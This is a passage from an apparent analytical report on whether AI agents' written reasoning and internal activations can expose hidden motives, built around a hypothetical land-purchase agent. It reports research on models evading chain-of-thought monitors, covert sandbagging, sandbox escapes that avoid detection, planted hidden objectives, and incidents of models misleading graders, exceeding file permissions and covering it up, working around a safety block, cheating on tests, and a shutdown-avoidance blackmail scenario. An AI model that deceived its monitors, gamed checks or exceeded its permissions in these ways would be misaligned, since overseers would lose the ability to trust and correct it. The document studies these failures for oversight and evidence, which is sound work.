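Reinforcement learning increased Astra's control over its chain of thought, the opposite of the effect reported in March. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that no grader put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause the difference. If so, keeping graders away from the chain of thought didn't prevent the model from gaining control over it.

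### Monitoring Astra under ordinary conditions

OpenAI then tested how well a monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, could tell what Astra was doing when nobody had given Astra a reason to hide anything. In some tasks, the researchers added something to the prompt, such as a hint, and asked the monitor whether the addition had influenced Astra's answer. In others, the monitor had to say which steps Astra had taken or whether its work had some property, such as involving cheating. The score combined how often the monitor recognised an influence, step or property that was present with how often it correctly ruled out one that was absent.

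The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths when it read only the reasoning, and it also did worse when it read the reasoning and actions together. It did better on Astra when it read only the actions, although OpenAI attributes part of that improvement to flaws in the tests.

Most of the loss happened because Astra's chains of thought were shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra's were long. This looks more like brevity than concealment, but it still removes evidence.

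In two groups of tasks, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion, the gap remained even when Astra wrote at length. The added material changed how often Astra gave certain answers, but the rationale in its reasoning looked independent of that material. A drainage argument from an agent that favoured the developer would look like this. On the patient-opinion questions, however, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's. An inspector who read only the raw reasoning could therefore miss an influence that the final answer disclosed.

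Astra's wording was also less frank than Sol's. On programming tasks with no legitimate solution, Astra often described a way around the rules as normal code cleanup, while Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not assume this was deliberate, but says it is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning.

The same document includes AISI's findings from its own tests of Astra. AISI could generally understand the model's raw reasoning, but found the style compressed and noticed more unclear phrases. Customers may have less information, because OpenAI gives them summaries instead of the raw reasoning, and these were sometimes missing, in up to 80% of cases during long simulated hacking tasks. If the same happened in the land case, the authority might have no summary of the steps that mattered.

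### Monitoring Astra when told to hide

In adversarial tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave and avoid detection. The table gives the share of misconduct that monitors caught. "Underperforming" means deliberately giving worse answers or writing worse code than the model could.

| What Astra did on instruction | What the monitor saw | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Underperformed on questions about dangerous knowledge | Reasoning only | Under 11% |
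| Underperformed on questions about dangerous knowledge | Reasoning and actions | Close to 0% |
| Underperformed on programming tasks | Reasoning only | 0% |
| Underperformed on programming tasks | Reasoning and actions | 2.1% |
| Attacked a decoy computer system | Reasoning and actions | 100% |
| Solved a long mathematics problem during a programming job | Reasoning and actions | 100% |

On the dangerous-knowledge questions, the monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's underperformance under the same instructions. It was a specialised monitor that looked for signs of underperformance. The monitor that also saw the actions was the first layer of OpenAI's general monitoring system, and it caught almost no underperformance on these questions by either model, even when nobody had asked the models to hide it. Because the monitors differ between rows, the one that saw more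 did not always catch more.

The results depend on whether the act looks wrong in itself. An attack on a decoy is suspicious whatever the attacker writes about it. A wrong answer, like the land agent's recommendation, could be an honest mistake, and only the motive makes it misconduct. OpenAI makes the same point about underperformance and concludes that if the model tried it covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

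A court may not solve the problem by ordering the supplier to run the agent again with an instruction to write out its reasons in full. OpenAI tried something similar on the impossible programming tasks, asking Astra to make its reasoning either easier or harder to monitor. The monitor caught less cheating than usual when Astra was trying to make its reasoning harder to monitor, but no more than usual when Astra was trying to make it easier.

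### How much Astra can work out without writing

Unwritten reasoning improved at the same time. In September, AISI measured Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI published another report on 2 December. A Chinese news account of it, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives a horizon of about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for the models AISI had tested before.

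A second group of researchers studied a wider range of problems in *Think Fast*, a 2026 paper. Using data up to April 2026, they forecast that unwritten horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, they ran their tests on Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Their figure for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes. Astra therefore seems to be more than three years ahead of the forecast.

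The estimate is rough because the tests were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37, and a test that a model nearly always passes cannot show where it would start to fail. When the researchers fitted the horizon to the real short-answer results alone, they got two and a half hours, which they did not believe. They added ten imaginary tests, with problems that would take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This reduced the horizon to about 19 minutes.

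With those imaginary tests included, the fitted curve is approximately

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / 18.7)^0.55)

where t is the number of minutes a person would need and p is the share of such problems that Astra solves without writing, after a correction for lucky guesses. At 18.7 minutes, p is one half. At a minute and a half it is about 80%, and at ten seconds about 93%. The curve is shallow, so Astra is unreliable well below its horizon and sometimes succeeds well above it.

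One reader objected that the imaginary tests had no basis in the data. The researchers replied that Astra already did badly on some much shorter puzzles, such as sudoku, so it would be surprising if it could do problems lasting a day or more. Leaving out the tests that Astra had nearly mastered, instead of adding imaginary ones, gave a horizon of 9 minutes. Among the tests that gave a usable figure, Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds on one kind of number puzzle to more than two hours on a task that involved spotting sabotage, with a median of 2 to 3 minutes.

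AISI's figure also has a weakness, because some of the mathematics problems may have been in Astra's training data. Both teams still found a large improvement. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 wider tests, and its accuracy was 19.5 percentage points higher on average.

### Causes across a model's life

In its study of 10 November 2026, OpenAI looked for the causes at each stage of a model's development and measured the same two abilities. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

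Unwritten reasoning improved as the underlying base model got better at predicting text. A base model is what a developer has after the first and largest stage of training, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of writing. Researchers score it by its perplexity, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) )

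A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity were better at unwritten reasoning. Some changes to the architecture also improved unwritten reasoning, which fits the argument about working memory.

The study traced controllability to later stages of training, so the two abilities can rise separately, and a supplier that avoided one cause could still be affected by the other. Every developer also wants lower perplexity, because it generally makes a model better at everything else. A supplier could follow all the advice about keeping graders away from the reasoning, and each new base model could still write down less of its reasoning.

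Another reason for the decline, Инк reports, is that developers want to save computing power, and generating text uses a lot of it. The land authority might prefer an agent that writes briefly because it is quicker and cheaper, without considering what an inspector would lose.

AISI had expected some of this. In May 2026 it published a report on how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. Its December report, by Taylor and colleagues, also covered monitors that see only actions, which an inspector would have to rely on if the reasoning became uninformative. The researchers had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. 凤凰网 reports that in the most weakly protected version, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off the monitor in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models.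 A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32% of its attempts.

Those rates exclude runs in which a model refused to try, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse on its own. The trend continued with OpenAI's next model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the company's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

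### A motive needs less text than a plan

An official who wanted to favour the developer would need only a few seconds to notice that a parcel adjoins the developer's land and decide in its favour. Problems of that length are well within Astra's unwritten horizon and were within GPT-5.5's, so the land agent could have left its motive unwritten even before Astra.

The longer horizon matters more for modest planning. An official might take ten minutes to work out which of several parcels the developer needs most, and whether a drainage argument for it would survive review. An agent built on an earlier model would probably have had to write some of this reasoning down. One built on Astra might not, but variation between subjects makes this hard to predict for land purchases.

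Readers of the Astra estimate disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that a few minutes of unwritten thought is enough for a person to ask whether they want to escape and which harmless-looking actions would let them explore the possibility, and that a model could repeat this any number of times during a long task. Another replied that an hour is too short for real long-term planning or for defeating good monitors, provided that AI companies are reasonably competent. Both could be right about the land agent. Choosing the developer's parcel over the one next door requires no long-term planning, but a scheme to assemble the developer's site over several years might take an official weeks to plan, far longer than any estimate of Astra's horizon.

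Models still leave text when they reason at length. For the test in the last row of the table of adversarial results, OpenAI chose mathematics problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and the monitor detected the work every time. The company found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside ordinary text on another subject. In its December report, AISI similarly found that recent models, though better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

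This protection has a gap for the landowner, because the agent has to leave only its preference unwritten. If it slightly favors the developer's land in each of fifty separate decisions without writing that down, the developer may get its whole site even though no single run contains a plan to provide it.

### Whether models hide reasons without being told to

Most of the evidence about Astra comes from tests that instructed it to conceal something. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses this, and adds that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. A model that can omit a word on request may never omit one to deceive. The November study gives some support to this reply, since according to Инк, the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some tests.

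Two of OpenAI's experiments come closer to testing whether a model will conceal its reasons without being told to, and their results differ. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, but didn't ask it to hide anything, the monitor caught about as much as before. In the decoy attack experiment, OpenAI had to instruct Astra to attack because the model seldom did so by itself. When OpenAI didn't mention a monitor, one that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present, again without asking it to hide anything, the monitor caught substantially fewer.

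It is also uncertain how far behaviour in tests carries over to ordinary work. Exame describes a November study in which OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real programming use. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or may do what it thinks the test calls for.

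A model can leave its reasons unwritten without trying to hide them. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each and that all five cheated without being told to. Their chains of thought often included no reasoning about the cheating, and some models wrote almost nothing about that step. When asked afterwards, they admitted the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone.

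If the land agent's silence about the developer is of this kind, the agent concealed nothing, and the landowner would find it hard to sustain her accusation of pretext. The developer's interest may still have decided the matter, but she could not prove it from the trace.

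## Reading purposes from inside the network

A reason that an AI agent never wrote down may still be detectable in its activations. Interpretability could give the landowner evidence that the developer's interest changed the land agent's choice, even if the chain of thought doesn't mention it. If the chain of thought does mention the developer, interpretability could help test whether that interest affected the choice.

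### Probes

A probe is a simple formula that estimates from a model's activations whether some property is present. An expert could build one for favouritism as follows:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the property. One prompt in each pair tells a model to favour a particular buyer, and the other tells it to consider drainage alone.
2. Run the model on all the prompts and record its activations h at one layer and one point in the text.
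3. Average the activations for each set of prompts and subtract one average from the other.
4. Use the difference, w, to score activations from new runs.

w = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

score = w · h

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. A high score means the new activations resemble those from the runs with favouritism. Other probes calculate w differently but use it in the same way.

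Anthropic built a probe like this for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in an April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). Anthropic designed it to detect signs that the model took its situation to be a test. Half the example prompts included a statement that the situation was a test, and the other half described the same situations without that statement. Anthropic found the probe somewhat noisy, and its scores agreed only weakly with those of another method.

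A probe shows correlation but does not establish cause. The land agent could score highly for favouritism because it had just read a letter from the developer, even if the letter made no difference to its choice. The probe might also have picked up an accidental difference between the two sets of prompts, such as a blunter tone in the instructions to favour a buyer.

### Tracing features

The activation of a single unit in a network is seldom meaningful by itself, because the same unit takes part in many unrelated computations. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activation that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a security risk. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how features combined to produce answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

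The researchers first trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for some of the network's original units. Each feature is active on few inputs, so they can label it by reading the passages that activate it most. For a given prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the next word. They drew the strongest connections as a diagram called an attribution graph. Where the replacement model did not match the original, they added a correction that nobody can interpret.

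One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The model had worked out an intermediate step without writing it. The graph also connected Dallas directly to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut at the same time.

An attribution graph describes causes within the replacement model, but it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

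### Intervening on a feature

Researchers can test such a hypothesis by changing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the output changes. In the Dallas example, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento", so the unwritten step had influenced its answer.

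In the land case, an expert could suppress the features that represent the developer while the agent compared parcels. If the agent then recommended the parcel next door, that would be evidence that the developer's interest had determined the original recommendation. This applies the but-for test inside the network. It could detect an interest the agent had inferred for itself, which an expert might miss if they only deleted the developer's letters from the files and reran the agent.

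An intervention can show that a feature matters without making its role clear. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to submit some code, so it searched for them in the memory of a running program. A feature Anthropic had labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at the time. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model approached the task by ordinary means. When they moderately amplified it, the model also searched less, because it more often called the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky act and its bad connotations.

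| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open in the land case |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Correlation: the activations resemble those recorded when the property was present | Whether the agent acted on the developer's interest or had only read about it |
| Feature tracing | A causal hypothesis: a route by which the concept may have led to the answer | Whether the original network follows the same route |
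| Intervention | Cause: changing the feature changes the decision | Why the agent gave the feature weight, and whether the change disturbed anything else |

Results from one model may not apply to another. Chen, Plaat and van Stein at Leiden University had two small models work on maths problems with and without written reasoning, then inserted features from the runs with reasoning into the runs without it. This made the answer more probable in the model with 2.8 billion weights but had no reliable effect in the one with 70 million.

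### An answer worked out backwards

The closest laboratory analogue of exposing a pretext is an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a math problem with a hinted answer. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, but it cannot calculate that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and gotten 4, which Anthropic says was incorrect. The model wrote out a calculation in which the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

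The attribution graph showed that the 0.8 came from the hint. The model had used the 4 from the user's hint and the next step, multiplying by 5, to work backwards to the cosine it would need. When the researchers suppressed the features involved, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the hint, the model wrote a calculation that led to the new answer.

For comparison, they asked the model for the square root of 0.64, which it can calculate. The graph showed it finding the square root of 64, and it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. When they asked for the cosine without giving a hint, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed a guess and no sign of a calculation, though the method could have missed one.

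The behavioural hint experiments seldom distinguish a rationalisation from an omission, but here the tracing identified a rationalisation. In the land case, the equivalent would be evidence that the agent started from the flood risk figure that would make its chosen parcel beat the neighbouring parcel, then wrote an estimate to match.

The experiment did not expose a pretext, because nothing in the graph showed that the model was trying to conceal the hint. The graph also did not show why the model used the hint, because the method does not trace why a network uses one part of a text rather than another. A tendency to agree with the user is only a guess at the reason. Lindsey and colleagues describe the example as somewhat artificial. They also knew roughly what they were looking for, and an investigator without a specific suspicion would have a harder task.

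### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can plant a purpose in a model to test whether investigators who don't know about it would find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the AI systems that score answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about these biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them.

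The model also began to act on biases that it had read about but never been trained to satisfy. For example, it ended poems with a verse about the poem. This suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. The result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the training data described the biases openly. In the land case, the code for the agent's training score might similarly reveal more than the agent's activations.

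Lindsey and colleagues later looked for the objective inside the same model. They found a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 short conversations tested, whatever the subject. When they removed the conversation format, it was active in only one. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. In another example, the model ended a list of law schools by urging the user to call the emergency number in 42% of its answers and to vote in 56%. With the features suppressed, these shares fell to 6% and zero.

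When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "chocolate", mostly through connections that did not involve the bias features. Training seems to have given it both the general objective and a direct habit of recommending chocolate. The land agent might likewise choose large riverside plots partly out of habit and partly because they suit the developer. Suppressing the features for the developer would then remove only some of the favouritism.

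Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a way to look for such objectives without first training a replacement model. Their Jacobian lens lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to write, either immediately or later on. At each layer, the lens uses an average calculated over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

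ranking = softmax(W · norm(J h))

J measures how a small change in the activations h would affect the final layer, at the same point in the text or a later one. Norm rescales the final layer's numbers, the matrix W converts them into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked words are those the activations tend to make the model say, whether or not it says them in this case.

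Gurnee and colleagues argue that these words reveal a small set of concepts the model can report and reason with, and that the model does much more processing it cannot report. They compare this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious access in people, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

When the model with the planted objective began an answer, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words, even on unrelated questions such as 17 times 23. Neither word appeared for a version trained without the objective.

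Another method produces whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation h in words, and another to rebuild the activation from the description z. Training reduced the average error

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. A description that leaves out important information should make the activation harder to rebuild. AI agents with this tool were better than agents without it at finding why the model built by Marks and colleagues misbehaved. They could succeed without seeing its training data, which matters for an outsider whom a supplier might refuse that data.

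### The British auditing games

Investigators did much worse in an exercise where their opponents could try to mislead them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe this exercise, run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by deliberately underperforming. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The team gave others harmless oddities that might look suspicious. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

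The second team had 160 person-hours to read answers, try different prompts and use probes, and classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, which is worse than chance.

The probes were more useful than reading the answers. They correctly detected deception by one sandbagging model in many tests. But the first team had also trained models to have harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, and these set off false alarms. The investigators had conflicting evidence and could not tell which readings to trust. If the landowner's expert reported a high score for favouritism, the supplier could reasonably ask whether the probe was reacting to the agent's style.

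Training the models on a single correct answer to a test question worked best. It restored full performance in every sandbagging model, though it also improved some of the others. A sudden improvement after so little training suggests that the model had the ability all along. There is no obvious equivalent for motive, because training the land agent to choose a different parcel would not reveal why it chose the first one.

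The exercise involved one team of investigators and ten models, including five from a practice round, so it cannot show how often these methods fail. The first team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models may have had no clear concept of sandbagging for a probe to detect. Taylor and colleagues think models that reason about their strategy might be easier to catch, or harder if they adapt to the investigation.

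### Unwritten motives in commercial models

Developers have also found signs of unwritten motives that nobody planted. During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, which are stored sets of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its script that read "No_macro_used=True". Its written output didn't explain the line. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, descriptions of the model's activations mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead the grader.

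This is closer to a pretext than the cosine experiment, because the model made a false statement and its activations suggested an aim to deceive. The evidence for that aim is still correlational. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for cause in a simpler setting. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the description of its activations to replace "reward" with "penalty", rebuilt the activations and fed the difference back into the model, which then gave odd numbers much more often.

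In another case, an early version of Mythos Preview needed to edit files without having permission. It inserted code into a configuration file that would run with greater privileges and then remove itself. In a code comment, the model wrote that removing the code would keep later file comparisons clean, a reason Anthropic calls technically plausible. But as the model removed the code, features that Anthropic associates with strategic manipulation became active, and a description of its activations read "cleanup to avoid detection", which suggests a different reason from the one in the comment. Anthropic says it has not seen such cover-ups in the final version.

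Activations can also support an innocent explanation. An early version of the model was told not to read database records containing the answer to its task, but one of its searches was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggested to Anthropic that this was an accident. Features for cheating appeared once the model had seen the answer. It then submitted that answer with a margin of error chosen to avoid suspicion. In the land case, an expert might similarly be able to tell whether the agent already favoured the developer when it opened the developer's letter or began to afterwards.

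Good behaviour can also have hidden reasons. Gurnee and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It never did so in 180 runs. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its activations, and in 71% of runs it also wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers suppressed the internal representations of these words, it wrote this in only 3% of runs and tried blackmail in 13 of 180. Its recognition of the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, though it still avoided blackmail in most runs after the suppression.

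### From a representation to a purpose

Finding a concept in a model's activations does not show that the model was pursuing it. The land agent has to represent the developer in its activations to read a letter from the developer, and perhaps even to obey an instruction to ignore the developer. Under the definitions of intention discussed earlier, the agent intended the developer's gain only if that gain made a difference to what the agent did.

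Signs of deception can be misleading in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged Opus 4.6's calculating tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception, which could be mistaken for evidence of a plan to mislead the user, but these references appeared only as it wrote the answer. An attribution graph suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and had relied mainly on its own result. The researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

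In another case, safety software stopped Mythos Preview from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for secrecy and for violating a policy became active, but descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features showed the model was getting around a check, not that the model thought doing so was wrong.

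Even incriminating words in a model's activations may only reflect what it has read. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, first from documents about cheating and then through reinforcement learning. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already prominent in its activations after it had read the documents alone. They became more prominent after it was rewarded for cheating, so they contained some information about its conduct, but their appearance alone did not prove that it had learned to cheat.

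Planted objectives may also be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers know what they planted, and can usually compare the model with a version that lacks it. A natural preference may be weaker, and there may be no version without it to compare. It may have no concept attached to it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised form of misconduct might run automatically, outside the concepts their lens can detect. If training has simply taught the land agent to overestimate flooding on large riverside plots, an expert could search its activations for the concept of the developer and find nothing.

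Checking a reading of motive is difficult because there is seldom a known answer to compare it with. In the auditing games, the password revealed which models were underperforming, but nothing comparable reveals what a model believed or wanted. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to detect whether Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested, they changed the circumstances in ways that should have made the belief stronger or weaker, such as making a test more realistic, and checked that their readings changed accordingly. An expert could do the same by instructing copies of the land agent to favour or ignore the developer. A successful test would show that the tool can detect instructed favouritism, but not that it can detect a preference from training.

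The investigator's choice of labels adds uncertainty. Anthropic looked for features matching concepts it had listed in advance, such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and Gurnee and colleagues counted words from their own list. The landowner's expert might label a feature "favouring the developer", while the supplier's expert labels the same feature "land with a single owner". Both labels might fit the passages that activate it. The experts could reduce this problem by agreeing on labels before they see what an intervention does, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

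Descriptions in ordinary sentences avoid fixed labels, but they can include invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions often made false claims about the text a model was reading. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several points in the text. Anyone can check such claims against the text, but claims about motive can't be checked that way.

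Most of these findings about commercial models come from Anthropic's work on its own models, to which outsiders have much less access. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute based partly on interviews with 25 experts, says that developers are starting to use simple probes in some products. It describes the more advanced methods as promising for audits but not yet mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them.

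### Training against activation monitors

Training a model against a monitor that reads its activations can make that monitor less reliable, as it can with a monitor that reads written reasoning, though the extent of the damage may differ. An agent's activations, unlike its text, must contain some trace of any influence still affecting its choice, but the agent could come to represent that influence in a form that a particular probe does not recognise.

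A model's activations may remain informative after training has stopped it from writing about its purposes. Marks and colleagues penalised their model for mentioning the biases it was exploiting, and it kept them secret when asked, but "reward" and "bias" still appeared in its activations. The training did not penalise the model for what a monitor found in those activations. If the land agent's supplier had penalised only written remarks about the developer, the agent's activations might still provide evidence of favouritism.

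Anthropic says it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, but it sometimes fixed training problems that the activations revealed. Such fixes could still favour misconduct that the features don't detect, much as OpenAI's repairs to its coding tasks removed only the exploits its monitor had caught. The landowner's expert would therefore need to know which internal monitors the supplier used during training and what it changed in response.

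## How much an incriminating or a clean trace proves

Suppose the landowner's expert searches the agent's entire trace for signs that it favoured the developer, and finds an admission, an ambiguous remark or nothing at all. How much her result should change the court's mind depends on how often an agent that favoured the developer would leave such a trace, and how often one that cared only about drainage would.

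The likelihood ratio (LR) compares the two probabilities:

LR = P(trace | favouritism) / P(trace | no favouritism)

The court starts with the odds it would have given before seeing the trace, then multiplies:

odds after = odds before × LR

A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, so the trace is worthless as evidence. *Reeves* can be read as the same reasoning without numbers, because a false explanation counts against an employer only if employers who discriminated give false explanations more often than employers who did not.

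### Why silence counts for less than an admission

The table uses invented probabilities and assumes that the court began with a 10% suspicion of favouritism.

| What the expert finds | Chance if the agent favoured the developer | Chance if it did not | LR | Suspicion rises or falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's name | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| A remark that the parcel would suit the developer | 50% | 10% | 5 | 36% |
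| A plan to favour the developer and cite drainage | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 82% |
| No such plan | 80% | 99.5% | 0.8 | 8% |

The last two rows describe the same search, but finding the plan changes the odds far more than not finding it. Let a be the chance that an agent with the bad motive writes it down, and b the chance that an innocent agent writes the same thing. An admission multiplies the odds of a bad motive by a/b, which can be very large if b is close to zero. A trace without an admission multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − b), which is never less than 1 − a. If only a fifth of agents with the bad motive write it down, a clean trace can't reduce the odds by more than a fifth, however careful the search.

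Silence is therefore strong evidence of innocence only if guilty agents nearly always give themselves away. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that when a misleading hint influenced an open-weight model's answer, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint in 11.8% of cases. At that rate, silence in both would reduce a 10% suspicion to about 1% at best. Someone who read only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint, so a silent answer would reduce the suspicion only to about 6%. Access to the reasoning makes silence stronger evidence, but the gain may be smaller for the land agent, because a planted hint is conspicuous and the agent may have learned not to mention the developer.

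Examining more traces may not help. If each trace from a guilty agent had an independent 20% chance of containing the plan, fifty clean traces would cut the odds of favouritism by a factor of more than 50,000. But if training has removed all mentions of such plans from the traces, a guilty agent will produce fifty clean traces as reliably as an innocent one, and the court will learn nothing from them.

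### What a monitor's flag was worth

Anwar and colleagues measured how often a monitor flagged programs before and after they repaired a model that hid its cheating. Before the repair, the monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheats and 2.9% of the other programs. In the better of the two repaired versions, it flagged 37.4% of the cheats and 3.9% of the others. A hypothetical set of 1,000 programs might contain 100 cheats.

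| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats flagged, out of 100 | 1.4 | 37.4 |
| Other programs flagged, out of 900 | 26.1 | 35.1 |
| Chance of cheating after a flag | 1.4 / 27.5 = 5% | 37.4 / 72.5 = 52% |
| Chance of cheating after a clean trace | 98.6 / 972.5 = 10% | 62.6 / 927.5 = 7% |

Before the repair, a clean trace left the suspicion unchanged, and a flag halved it. The halving was probably an accident, and it is safer to conclude that this monitor's flags were very weak evidence. The model cheated so often that only 105 of its programs were not cheats, and the monitor flagged three of those. If it had flagged only one, a flag would have raised the suspicion to about 14%.

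The 10% starting figure is an assumption too. The concealing model actually cheated in 86.3% of its programs, so 9 of the 12 programs the monitor flagged were cheats. A supplier could truthfully say that three quarters of the monitor's flags were right, although flagged programs were less likely to be cheats than programs picked at random.

After the repair, a flag is much stronger evidence of cheating, but the 52% chance of cheating is also imprecise. It depends on the recall of 37.4%, which is an average over five training runs with a standard error of 7.2 percentage points. If the true recall were 30%, the chance of cheating after a flag would be about 46%, below the "more likely than not" standard that applies in most civil cases.

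None of these rates would apply to the land agent. The model and its monitor were both versions of the same small model, the tasks were short programming exercises, and hidden tests showed which programs were cheats, whereas no equivalent test exists for favouritism. The court needs detection and false-alarm rates for this kind of misconduct by this agent. A supplier cannot substitute evidence that its agent's reasoning is clear and complete, because a model can score well on every leading measure of reasoning quality and still evade monitors, as *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns.

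### Mentioning a reason without acting on it

False alarms deserve as much attention as missed cheats, because an innocent agent can easily write something that looks bad. For example, the land agent has to read the developer's letter, and a conscientious agent might write that the developer's wishes should carry no weight. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes false alarms from a monitor built on the small model GPT-4o mini. In one case, the observed model considered a cue that experimenters had planted in the question, resisted it and answered correctly, but the monitor still reported misbehaviour. In another, the monitor dismissed a model's careful check of a cue as "circular thinking".

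A model that reasons candidly is particularly likely to draw suspicion. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested models on hiring, lending and university admissions, and found that xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast wrote most openly about applicants' demographic characteristics. An inspector who only counted mentions of race or sex would suspect Grok most, even if another model gave those characteristics weight without mentioning them.

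One remedy is to judge only the model's final decision. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) uses an AI judge to detect decisions that a model made to preserve itself, and instructs the judge to ignore any thoughts of self-preservation before the final decision. This avoids condemning a model for a temptation it overcame. But the rule would work poorly for pretext, because the land agent's incriminating thought would come before the final statement about drainage.

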